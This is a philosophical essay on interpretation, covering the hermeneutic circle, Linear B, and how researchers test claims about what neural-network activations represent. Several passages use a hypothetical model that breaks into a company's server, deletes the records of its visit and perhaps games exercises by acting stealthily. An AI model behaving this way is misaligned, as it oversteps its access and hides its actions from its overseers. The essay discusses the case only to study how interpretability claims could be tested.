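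Ruben's account works best when the words are unambiguous. The meaning of an ambiguous word such as "pounds" depends on the rest of its sentence, though seldom on the rest of the book.

A reader may also need to know very little about the whole. Bisschop observes that understanding a text as a whole can mean understanding one thing that is true of all of it, such as its genre. We can often recognise a recipe in a language we don't speak, from the list at the top and the numbered steps below, and then guess that the words beside the quantities name ingredients. This guess relies on an idea of the whole, but we got that idea from the layout, not from the words we are trying to interpret.

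Bisschop also distinguishes several senses of "depends". It can mean that readers simply attend to both the parts and the whole, that they cannot understand either without the other, or that they must justify their reading of each by appeal to the other. Taylor's premise 4 is about grounds, so it requires the last sense.

Mantzavinos thinks the hermeneutic circle arises when a reader forms an interpretation, not when the reader tests one. He therefore considers it a subject for psychology and denies that it has anything to do with justification. For example, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked eye movements and found that readers pause longer on an unfamiliar word, then pause again at the end of the phrase that contains it, where they have to fit it in with the rest. Mantzavinos notes that psychologists explain such findings without mentioning a hermeneutic circle.

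This may be a good description of how people read, and it makes Gadamer's account somewhat less mysterious. But it doesn't answer Taylor's second form, in which the interlocutor already has the interpretation and wants to know why he should accept it.

Mantzavinos is more convincing when he denies that the circle is a logical one, as the German philosopher of science Wolfgang Stegmüller also does. A circular proof assumes the conclusion it is meant to establish. An interpreter would make this mistake if she argued that a word means "tripod" because the text is about tripods, and that the text is about tripods because the word means "tripod". If she has other evidence for either claim, the two can support each other without fallacy.

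### Readings as hypotheses

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal holds that interpreters get such evidence the way scientists do, by the hypothetico-deductive method. They propose a hypothesis, derive consequences from it and other assumptions, and check whether the consequences hold. Føllesdal says interpretation is this method applied to meaningful material, such as texts and actions.

One of his cases is Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*, in which a strange passenger appears on a ship at night and asks Peer for his corpse. Critics disagree about who or what the passenger is. Suppose a critic proposes that he is death. We might then expect him to claim Peer when the ship goes down, but he assures Peer that nobody dies in the middle of the last act. The critic can answer that death is only postponing its visit, but this is an extra assumption, and a rival reading may not need it. A critic's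 evidence can also include the author's letters and other works, or how often certain words occur.

On this view, premise 1 is incomplete, because a reading should make sense of the passages that suggested it and also fit passages the interpreter had not considered. The literary theorist E. D. Hirsch took a similar position. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* quotes him as saying that an interpretive hypothesis is "ultimately a probability judgment that is supported by evidence". Such a judgment can be well supported without being certain.

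Mantzavinos explains a known weakness of the method in *Hermeneutics*. If evidence confirms a hypothesis because the hypothesis implies it, the evidence also confirms that hypothesis combined with any unrelated claim. An inscription that mentions three cauldrons would confirm "this is an inventory", and equally "this is an inventory and the scribe disliked his work". Oliver Scholz calls this the relevance problem and recommends accepting whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos objects that people don't agree on what makes an explanation the best one. He relies instead on critical discussion among interpreters.

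Stegmüller reached a similar conclusion from the natural sciences in a 1979 essay that compared a medieval love poem by Walther von der Vogelweide with the quasar 3C 273. Quasars are very bright, distant objects that look like stars. Astronomers couldn't identify the lines in this one's spectrum until Maarten Schmidt realised in 1963 that several were ordinary hydrogen lines, all shifted towards the red by about 16 per cent. The lines matched hydrogen only if the whole spectrum had shifted, and the main reason to believe in the shift was that it made them match. But the same shift also placed another hydrogen line in the infrared, where Schmidt's colleague J. B. Oke observed it.

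Stegmüller argued that people who test a hypothesis, whether about a poem or a quasar, have to separate the facts from the background knowledge they use to interpret them. No rule determines how to do this, so the researchers in a field have to discuss and agree on what to treat as fact for the test. His solution shows that astronomers depend on a shared understanding too, and that this hasn't stopped them from making discoveries. It doesn't refute premise 7, because Taylor's interlocutor hasn't joined the agreement.

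The philosopher Michael Martin uses this comparison against Taylor, arguing that natural scientists face a problem like the hermeneutic circle and still test their theories objectively, so interpreters of human action can be objective too. The comparison refutes the claim that a circle makes objective testing impossible in every field, but it doesn't show that interpreters of a riot have anything as useful as Oke's infrared line. Taylor asks whether people riot to get a hearing, to redress a humiliation, or out of blind anger. Two historians may agree about which buildings burned and still disagree about whether burning the tax office was a demand or an outburst.

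If premise 7 means that two people share nothing, it also describes a rare situation. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume a good deal of agreement with a speaker to identify what the speaker is talking about. So people who can recognise that they disagree about a text or a riot probably share some readings. But Taylor needs only the weaker claim that the readings they share don't cover the point in dispute.

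### The comparison with physics

In 1971 Taylor was willing to say that natural science had met the empiricist ideal of verification. Terry Pinkard objected in 1976 that natural scientists don't have brute data either. He asked why anyone should expect more from the human sciences if natural scientists manage without such data. On this view, Taylor mistook a difficulty that every science faces for one peculiar to the study of people.

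Kuhn raised a related objection in *The Natural and the Human Sciences*, where he disputed Taylor's view that the heavens are the same for every culture. Greek astronomers grouped the sun and moon with Mars and Jupiter as planets, and did not count the earth as one. Kuhn concluded that neither the sky nor a society can be described in neutral categories. But he didn't think this made the natural and human sciences alike. Natural scientists inherit their categories from earlier interpreters and then mostly use them to solve problems, while researchers in the human sciences seem to reinterpret constantly.

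These objections refute Taylor's original contrast but not his premises about interpretation. If anything, they show that those premises also apply to physics.

*Returning to the Interpretive Turn* (2013) defends Taylor by arguing that his contrast between the natural and human sciences rests on a view of what human beings are, namely that they live by interpretations of themselves, and never depended on brute data. The essay criticizes Pinkard and Martin for largely neglecting this side of his work. Astronomers don't change a star by thinking about it differently, but a person who comes to see his anger as a response to injustice may be angry in a different way afterwards. Self-interpretation is also Taylor's deepest reason for thinking that nobody can predict human history exactly, because people invent new ways of understanding themselves and an observer can't describe the future in terms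 that nobody has thought of yet.

The defence restores a difference between stars and people, but it gives less support to the claim that readings can't be tested. Even though a historian can't predict what the next generation will think, she can predict the contents of an unopened letter from the last century and then open it to check. The defence also narrows the argument, since the contrast now applies only to things that interpret themselves.

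Taylor later moved closer to his critics on objectivity. *Returning to the Interpretive Turn* cites his later essay "Explanation and Practical Reason", in which he argues that people can rationally compare two theories without a neutral standard for judging them. For example, one theory may explain a success that its rival cannot. This improves on his 1971 position, in which only those who held the better theory could recognise it as better, because it gives an opponent who accepts that the success happened a reason to change sides.

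### Ventris and Linear B

The decipherment of Linear B shows how much interpreters can work out from readings that depend on one another. Linear B is a script that archaeologists found on clay tablets at Knossos in Crete and later at Pylos on the Greek mainland. For half a century nobody could read it or identify its language. But Arthur Evans, who excavated Knossos, could tell that the tablets were accounts because they had numerals beside small drawings of things such as chariots and jars.

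The script has nearly ninety signs for sounds. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a system with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. In the 1940s, the American classicist Alice Kober noticed that some words came in groups with the same beginning and different endings. Latin written in syllables would show a similar pattern. The forms *dominus*, *domini* and *domino* would start with the same two signs, followed by different signs for *nu*, *ni* and *no*. Someone who couldn't pronounce any of the signs could still infer that these last three shared a consonant.

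Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended this method into a grid. He put signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and signs that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. He could do this without knowing what any row or column sounded like. Once he had a few correct sounds, he could use the grid to work out many others, but a few wrong ones would spread in the same way.

In 1952 Ventris tried some guesses. One sign was so common at the start of words that it was probably a plain vowel, and he took it to be *a*. Two others looked like the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. If those were right, the sign where the *n* row met the *i* column had to be *ni*. He also suspected that certain words found at Knossos but not at Pylos were names of Cretan towns. One of these now read *a-?-ni-?*, which he took to be *a-mi-ni-so*,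 or Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos. That gave him *mi* and *so*. With *so* he had the *o* column, and a three-sign word became *?o-no-so*, which he read as *ko-no-so*, Knossos.

Each step relied on others. The reading of Amnisos supported the value *so*, the value *so* helped to produce the reading of Knossos, and the appearance of Knossos made the reading of Amnisos more believable. This is what Taylor describes in premise 4. But Ventris couldn't read the signs however he liked, because each new value applied everywhere the sign occurred. When he put the values into other words, some of them resembled Greek, including words for "boy", "girl" and "so many". He had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, so his presuppositions didn't favour this result.

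#### The tripod tablet

Many scholars still had doubts, partly because the spelling rules Ventris needed were so loose. The script didn't distinguish *l* from *r*, and scribes left out an *s* or *n* at the end of a word. The signs *pa-te* could be the Greek for "father" or "all", and a determined reader might find Greek in almost anything written this way.

The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos in 1952, and he cleaned them the following spring. One listed vessels, with a drawing and a number for each entry. He tried Ventris's sound values on it.

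| Drawing | Number | Signs beside it, in Ventris's values | Greek reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod cauldron | 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods |
| Tripod cauldron | 1 | *ti-ri-po* | tripod |
| Vessel with four handles | 1 | *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared |
| Vessel with three handles | 1 | *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared |
| Vessel with no handles | 1 | *a-no-we* | without ears |

Greek had a special form for pairs of things, and the word for "tripod" has that form in the entry where the number is two. Blegen wrote to tell Ventris this and asked whether coincidence could be excluded.

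A rough calculation suggests that it could. Suppose someone had assigned sixty syllables to sixty signs at random. The chance that three particular signs would come out as *ti*, *ri* and *po* is 1 in 60 × 59 × 58, or about 1 in 205,000. The spelling is loose, so other sequences might also have passed for a suitable word. But even if a thousand sequences would have passed, the chance would still be about 1 in 205, and the words for the handles would have to match as well. Ventris hadn't used this tablet to work out his values, so he could not have adjusted them to fit it.

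#### What remained a reading

The check still involved interpretation at several points. First, someone had to see a few lines scratched in clay as a pot with three legs. This is interpretation only in a very thin sense, because supporters and opponents of Ventris described the drawings the same way and counted the same handles. The drawings were brute relative to this dispute, in the sense used earlier for activations.

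Treating the words as descriptions of the drawings required a further assumption, since they might have named the vessels' owners or the rooms where the vessels stood. The tablet gives some reason to reject these alternatives, because the same signs appear beside the vessels with four handles and different signs appear beside those with three. Anyone can see this pattern without assigning sounds to the signs.

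The Greek readings depended on much more background knowledge. The classical Greek word for "four" begins with a *t*, so a reader who recognises *qe-to-ro* as "four" has to accept what linguists had worked out about an older form of the language, partly by comparing it with Latin *quattuor*. The tablet calls the vessels with handles *di-pa*, which seems to be Homer's *depas*. But Homer's word has an *e* where the tablet has an *i*, and it usually means a drinking cup, whereas the drawings look like large jars. Scholars accepted the identification anyway, because so much else on the tablet fitted.

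Other words on the same tablet have no drawing to support them. One phrase probably means that the cauldrons are of Cretan workmanship, and specialists have disagreed about whether the word before it is a man's name. So the drawings supported the sound values strongly and some of the translations well, but the rest of the text had only indirect support.

A few scholars still rejected the decipherment. A. J. Beattie, who taught Greek at Edinburgh, published an attack on it in 1956. He was much like the stubborn interlocutor in Taylor's argument, since he knew Greek as well as anyone and didn't accept that the readings made sense. Some doubters suspected that Ventris had seen the tablet beforehand and built his values on it. They were conceding that the match was too good for chance. They had also turned the dispute into a question about dates, which the excavators could answer from their records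 without interpreting any Greek.

Linear B was a favourable case because its language turned out to be one that scholars already knew. Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B. Scholars can pronounce much of it by borrowing Linear B's sounds, but they have not convincingly matched the result to any known language, and the script has no accepted decipherment.

### Three theses

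Writers who invoke the hermeneutic circle may mean any of three theses. The most modest is that readings depend on other readings. Taylor's argument supports this, though a reading need not depend on a whole text or on the reading it is meant to justify. Even the tripod tablet counted as evidence only for people who could read drawings and knew some Greek. But evidence can be strong despite this dependence, and astronomers who interpret a spectrum are in a similar position.

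The argument also supports the separate thesis that readings can't be certain, if certainty means that nobody could ever propose a rival. Someone could still claim that the words on the tablet match the drawings by an extraordinary accident. But Taylor himself considered this standard absurdly severe, and it would make Schmidt's interpretation of the quasar uncertain too, so the thesis gives no special reason to distrust interpretation.

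Neither of these implies that readings can't be tested. Blegen's tablet could have shown four handles beside the word for "three-eared", which would have counted against Ventris's decipherment. The test worked because both sides interpreted the drawings in the same way, and their interpretation didn't depend on his sound values. Taylor's argument supports the narrower conclusion that a test can settle a dispute only if the parties share some reading that is independent of the one in question. The parties to the Linear B dispute shared such a reading, but people who disagree about a riot may not. For the model that broke into the server, investigators would need an observation that the two accounts of its thinking predict differently, and that supporters of both accounts would describe in the same words.

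## Whether a network contains meanings to be read

Nobody who argued about the tablet from Pylos doubted that it meant something, since a scribe had written it to keep track of vessels. But a network's activations come from training rather than from a writer, and researchers who say that a neuron represents prices may be seeing a meaning that isn't there, as people see faces in clouds. If so, a dispute over whether the neuron represents prices or currency words would have no right answer for a test to find.

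### Taylor's three conditions

*Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* sets three conditions for an object of interpretation. We must be able to say that it makes sense or fails to. We must be able to distinguish its meaning from its expression, so that someone could express the same meaning in another way. And there must be a subject who expresses that meaning or finds it meaningful.

Taylor uses patterns in rock formations and snow crystals to explain why meaning needs a subject. These patterns have a kind of coherence, and the same pattern can appear in different crystals, but nobody expresses anything by them. One observer might group snow crystals by whether their arms branch and another by their thickness. Taylor says the choice between such groupings is arbitrary without a subject for whom the crystals mean something.

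Activations meet the first two conditions fairly easily. Researchers already complain that polysemantic neurons make no sense, and look for directions that do. The distinction between vehicle and content is also close to Taylor's distinction between expression and meaning. For example, two separately trained networks might well use different neurons to track the same thing, such as prices.

The subject is harder to identify. The people who wrote the training texts meant something by their words, but they knew nothing about the neuron. Researchers find the neuron meaningful, but an observer can also find a snow crystal meaningful. The model itself qualifies only if it is a subject at all. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that even the words a language model writes have no meaning, because meaning requires the right kinds of intentions and models can't plausibly have them.

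But later layers of a network take the neuron's activation as input, and their weights make some differences in it matter more than others. Nothing in a snow crystal depends on the branching of its arms in this way. Suppose the model's output is much the same whether the neuron is at 5.9 or 7.2, but changes sharply below 4. Then the network itself groups the activations in a way that no researcher chose. So a grouping of activations need not be arbitrary, even if the network has no subject in it.

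Some interpretability research may not need meanings. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) describe interpretation as something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. A researcher who replaces thousands of multiplications with a short rule has interpreted the network in this sense, and can check the rule against the multiplications. Much of the work on how networks compute is interpretation of this kind. But this sense of interpretation doesn't help with the claim that a model knew someone was testing it, because that claim concerns what the model's internal states were about.

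### Information, use and error

Many philosophers of cognitive science define representation in a way that doesn't mention a subject. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that they widely endorse and worked out how to test each one on a language model. Her conditions concern a pattern of activations, meaning all the activations that one component produces across the inputs of some task. The pattern represents a property of the inputs if it meets these criteria:

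- **Information:** the pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on a particular input.

We can apply these criteria to the invented neuron. For Information, Harding uses a standard measure, the *mutual information* between a property *Z* and the activations *h*:

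*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is a person's uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Three of the six texts state a price, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. The activation removes all of it, so it gives 1 bit of information. Four of the six end in a word that can name a currency, so the uncertainty about that property starts at 0.92 bits, and the activation again removes all of it. The neuron therefore carries information about both properties on these texts. Harding would confirm this by testing probes on new texts.

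Information in the activations may play no part in what the model does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether a property can be decoded from a representation and whether later computation uses it, and notes that probing alone can't answer the second question. To test Use, Harding would reduce the information about prices, leave the information about other properties unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. She can't directly observe how the later layers extract information from the neuron, so she uses successful probes as a proxy for those layers.

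Suppose each probe calculates a probability from the activation *a* with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2(*a* − *c*))), where *c* is the cut-off at which the probability is one half. The price probe has its cut-off at 4.5 and the currency-word probe at 1.65, which are the midpoints of the gaps between the groups in the original table. The neuron's activation on a new text, "The truck carried 900 pounds", is 6.1.

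| Text | Activation at the last word | Probability of a price | Probability of a currency word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, unchanged | 7.2 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Ticket, neuron held at 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% | over 99% |
| Truck, unchanged | 6.1 | 96% | over 99% |
| Truck, neuron held at 3.1 | 3.1 | 6% | 95% |

Holding the neuron at 4.5 on the text about the ticket makes the price probe no better than guessing and hardly affects the other probe. Suppose the researchers then add "which seems very" and the probability of "expensive" as the next word is 0.21, compared with 0.48 without the intervention. This is evidence that the model was using information about the price.

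The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model that has to choose a verb after "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99%. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the probability should split between "is" and "are". If "was" rises to 99% instead, the change doesn't show that the model was using this information.

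The text about the truck allows a test of Misrepresentation because it states no price, yet the price probe gives a probability of 96%. Harding's test is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. If lowering the neuron's activation to 3.1 makes the model more likely to call the load "heavy" and less likely to call it "expensive", then the original activation misrepresented a weight as a price.

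*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains why theories based on information have had difficulty with error. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that only carried information could never be wrong. Mutual information is less strict, so a neuron can predict prices well across many texts and still be wrong about the truck's price.

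On Harding's account, "this neuron represents prices" becomes a set of claims about regularities and causes, which researchers can test. The invented results favour prices over currency words, because changing the neuron hardly affected the currency-word probe. This inference assumes that the later layers respond to the neuron roughly as the probes do. If those layers just respond more strongly as the activation rises, "expensive" would become less likely whether the neuron represents prices or currency words. Harding treats the choice of suitable probes as an open problem. Researchers also can't control for properties they haven't thought of. The neuron might track shopping, and nobody in the example fitted a probe for that.

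It is harder to tell what an internal state represents when two properties nearly always occur together. Philosophers often discuss a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Nearly all such things in its pond are flies, so a cell in the frog's visual system carries much the same information about flies as about small, dark, moving things, and the frog uses that information to catch food. An experimenter can flick a pellet past the frog and watch it snap, but this doesn't show whether the cell misrepresented the pellet as a fly or correctly represented it as a small, dark, moving thing.

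Harding accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which of two correlated properties a pattern represents, and says that her criteria do little to determine exactly what it represents. This is a serious limitation if we expect every pattern to have one correct description. But researchers can still report that two descriptions passed the same tests, and others can check that report.

Philosophers who broadly agree with Harding also dispute her list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out Misrepresentation and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes it less general. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider Misrepresentation redundant for their purposes. Their four criteria for belief are accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. So a pattern might count as a representation on one list but not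 on another. The disagreement is a limited problem because researchers can publish a result for each criterion, and people who prefer different lists can agree on all the results.

### Training history and links with the world

Other philosophers look outside the network for what fixes meaning, either to what a state normally responds to in its surroundings or to what evolution or training selected it for. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) develops a theory of this kind for AI, which explains content by a system's history and its connections with the world. The book introduces the problem with the story of Lucie, whose mortgage application a bank turns down after an AI system called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550.

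Lucie asks why "550" is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but she can't find the answer there. The training history is more useful. Programmers gave the system millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and the system adjusted its weights until its outputs came close to their scores. The same initial program might have predicted people's political affiliation or favourite films if it had been trained on other data.

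If history determines meaning, investigators can check a meaning claim against training records, much as Blegen's excavators could use theirs to settle when a tablet was dug up. But the training records contain much more information about "550" than about anything inside the network. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle that has produced the number 13,483 and asks what it means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. The programmers scored only the final output, so training shaped this neuron only through its effect on that output.

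History may not settle the frog's case either. Frogs that caught flies were also catching small, dark, moving things, so both descriptions fit the history of natural selection equally well. The same problem would arise for the invented neuron if "pounds" nearly always meant money in the training texts.

These theories also imply that a network's internals alone don't determine what they mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical composition. People there who say "water" refer to that liquid, even if their internal states match ours. An investigator who knew every weight and activation might therefore still not know what the model's states are about. Chalmers suggests giving the investigator the relevant facts about the environment,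 or using descriptions that don't depend on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here".

### The best overall interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett approached meaning by interpreting a whole agent. On their view, often called *interpretivism*, an agent has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation attributes to it.

In 1973 Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker while starting with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs, a task he called *radical interpretation*. Suppose a man agrees with the sentence "Es regnet" whenever it is raining. An interpreter who assumes the man is usually right about the weather can infer that the sentence means "It is raining". If he agrees with it on a dry day, he may be mistaken, or the sentence may mean something else. The interpreter therefore has to work out his beliefs and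 meanings together, and prefers the combination that makes him mostly right and reasonable.

Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about a person, Karl. He stated the problem, in a line Chalmers quotes, as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Dennett put more weight on prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system really does have beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board.

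Lewis admitted that nobody could know Karl's brain well enough to carry out his project. Chalmers thinks the project is more realistic for AI, because researchers can know almost everything about a network's computation. He wants them to look for *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or something the model is supposing. Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes.

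Chalmers expects a good theory of content to rely on both information and use, but he says that nobody has a complete one yet. He doesn't commit the project to interpretivism. He also warns that a feature may not be a concept. Researchers found a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

Suppose two investigators write thought logs for the model that broke into the company's server. In the first log, the model judges that the server is part of an exercise and wants to complete the exercise. In the second, the model judges that the server is real and wants to complete its task whatever the consequences. Both logs explain the break-in. If the model also deleted the records of its visit, that seems to support the second log, since a model has little reason to hide its visit in an exercise.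 But the first investigator can add that the model believed the exercise rewarded stealth.

If the model has this extra belief, we would also expect it to cover its tracks in other exercises, at least where it has reason to think stealth earns points. If it doesn't, the investigator has to change the log again or give it up. On an interpretivist view, then, evidence can count for or against the claim that the model knew the server was real, but only together with claims about what else it believed and wanted. Duhem made a similar point about hypotheses in physics. Two logs might also fit all the evidence equally well, a possibility Quine raised about translation.

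Interpretivism has more trouble with what is happening inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks each one up. We could interpret its behaviour as easily as a person's, but few people would say it believed what it printed. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects more generally that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Lewis's interpreter could examine the mechanism and find the stored replies. But the interpreter would then need a reason to say this mechanism can't support beliefs, and a good fit with behaviour doesn't provide one.

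Chalmers later proposed a more cautious vocabulary in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief is defined the way interpretivists define a belief, except that Chalmers stipulates the definition and doesn't offer it as a theory of belief. Investigators could say that the model quasi-believed the server was real without claiming that the model had a mind. Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs as well, so we learn little about a system's mechanisms from knowing that it has them. Quasi-beliefs may still be enough for investigators who only want to predict whether a clearer test environment would prevent another break-in.

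### Walls and rocks

John Searle denied that a computer contains any meaning, or even any computation, independently of an observer. He argued in the early 1990s that computation is something people assign to physical objects, not a physical property like mass. On a common definition, an object runs a program if its physical states correspond to the program's steps. Searle said that on that definition the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program.

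Putnam had given a more detailed argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Philosophers usually illustrate it with a rock. A program might go through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If we define A as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for any program of this simple kind and any object that never returns to exactly the same physical state.

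If computation required only this, saying that a network computes whether a text states a price would be no more informative than saying the same of a rock. Neither claim could be tested, because a suitable definition could make either one true.

Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that Putnam's definition covers only what the rock actually did. A program also determines what would have happened with a different input or starting state, and a real implementation has to get these counterfactuals right. The definition of A and B doesn't specify what the rock would have done if a cloud had covered the sun. Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial could still satisfy this requirement for simple programs without inputs. He therefore also required that the separate parts of a program's state correspond to separate parts of the object.

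Neural networks meet both requirements. If someone changes "dollars" to "metres", the network computes new activations with the same weights, and the computer stores each neuron's value separately. Researchers test such counterfactuals whenever they overwrite an activation and observe the output.

Searle anticipated this sort of reply. He accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but thought that nothing in physics is a symbol until someone treats it as one. For example, suppose an electronic circuit's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The circuit computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does. The counterfactuals are the same either way, so they can't determine which function is right.

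Links with the world leave less room for this kind of relabelling. Suppose one sensor sends the circuit a high voltage when a door is open, another does the same for a window, and a high output voltage rings a bell. The bell rings only when both are open, whatever we call the voltages. Similarly, calling the invented neuron's high activations "low" wouldn't change which texts produce them or what the model writes next.

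A defender of Searle can accept all this and still say that the neuron means something only to us. On this view, "550" is a credit score because people at the bank treat it as one. Researchers can test every value, regularity and causal claim about a network, but a claim about meaning adds no further fact to test. They choose between "prices" and "currency words" by asking which label is more useful.

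This seems to leave something out, because correcting the activation improved the text about the truck. Searle's defender can reply that what counts as an improvement depends on a standard, which people supplied because they wanted sensible sentences. Harding also takes the task and its measure of success as given, and doesn't try to show that a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. So she and Searle's defender could run the same experiments on the invented neuron and accept the same results. Searle's defender would disagree more sharply with an interpretivist about the server, because the defender would deny that the model took the server to be anything at all.

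## Describing neurons in words and scoring the descriptions

People who study a neural network need words for what its neurons do. Researchers have one standard procedure for writing these descriptions and another for scoring them. Scoring depends on interpretation, even though a program computes the score by comparing two columns of numbers. One column contains predictions, and a person or a model has to understand the description to make them.

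### How a neuron gets its description

To describe a neuron in words, a researcher runs a large collection of texts or pictures through the network and keeps the inputs on which that neuron's activation was highest. She then writes down what they seem to have in common. This works for a few neurons, but GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 of them. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 13 years of full-time work.

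In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4, then the company's best model. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, sets out three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a few excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token written beside it on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short phrase saying when the neuron is active.
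2. Another copy of GPT-4 receives the phrase and some different excerpts, without their activations. It predicts the activation at each token from the phrase.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations. This is the description's score.

We call the model that writes the phrase the *describer* and the model that predicts from it the *judge*. A person can do either job.

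If *a* stands for the recorded activations, *p* for the predictions, and a bar for an average, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

The score is 1 when the two columns rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0 when they have no such relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Bills and colleagues found more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL with a description that scored at least 0.8, but the average over all neurons was only about 0.15.

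### Three descriptions of one neuron

Another invented neuron has one activation per text, to keep the arithmetic short. Description A is "courtroom events", B is "prison sentences", and C is "somebody decides another person's fate". For each description, a judge predicts an activation of 10 for texts that fit and 0 for texts that don't.

| Text | Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He parked behind the station | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
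| The recipe needs two eggs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The judge gave him six years | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The jury found her not guilty | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The average activation is 4, so the activations differ from their average by −4, −2, 4 and 2. The predictions from description A differ from their own average by −5, −5, 5 and 5. Multiplying each activation difference by the matching prediction difference and adding the results gives 20 + 10 + 20 + 10 = 60. The sums of the squared differences are 40 and 100, so the correlation is 60 / √4,000, or about 0.95. Description B does not cover the jury, and its correlation is about 0.73.

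The score depends on the pattern of the predicted activations but not on their scale, so A would still score 0.95 if the judge predicted 1 instead of 10. C gets the same score as A because it picks out the same two texts. A researcher who had thought only of A might well see 0.95 and not look for other descriptions.

Two more texts break the tie between A and C. "The lawyer asked the witness to speak up" describes a courtroom event in which nobody's fate is decided, and "The coach dropped him from the team" describes someone's fate being decided outside a courtroom. Suppose the neuron's activations on these texts are 1 and 7. Over all six texts, A's score falls to 0.32 and C's rises to 0.96. The activations could separate the two descriptions only after someone had thought of C and written texts on which A and C predict different activations. The scoring procedure doesn't generate rival descriptions,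 and a fourth might still tie with C on all six texts.

### Newer ways of scoring

Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive, so many researchers now give the judge an easier task. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues used two such tasks. In *detection*, they showed the judge a mixture of texts that did and did not activate a feature and asked which ones fitted the description. In *fuzzing*, they highlighted words in each text and asked whether those words fitted the description.

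With yes-or-no scoring, someone also has to choose how high an activation must be to count as active. In the table of four texts, if any activation above 0 counts, the text about the eggs is active, and A gets three texts right and B gets two. If only activations above 5 count, A gets all four right and B gets three. Neither cut-off is a mistake. Researchers will prefer the low one if they think the weak activation on the egg text is part of the neuron's function, and the high one if they think it is unimportant.

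Other researchers have changed how the describer works. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods that write a description in a single pass work poorly on neurons that activate on several distinct concepts. They consider such neurons widespread in large language models, so they divide the work among several language-model agents. This seems reasonable if the neurons do mix concepts. But a description made of several parts joined by "or" has more ways to fit the data than a one-part description, so a higher score might reflect the extra parts rather than a better understanding of the neuron. Some researchers also now doubt that the mixing is as common as Liu and colleagues suppose.

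### The cat-and-car neuron

Much of the belief in mixed neurons goes back to a few examples. The most famous is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah and colleagues described it in 2020 in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*. It responded strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Neurons like this one led them to reject the hopeful idea that every neuron would yield an understandable concept if someone investigated it seriously.

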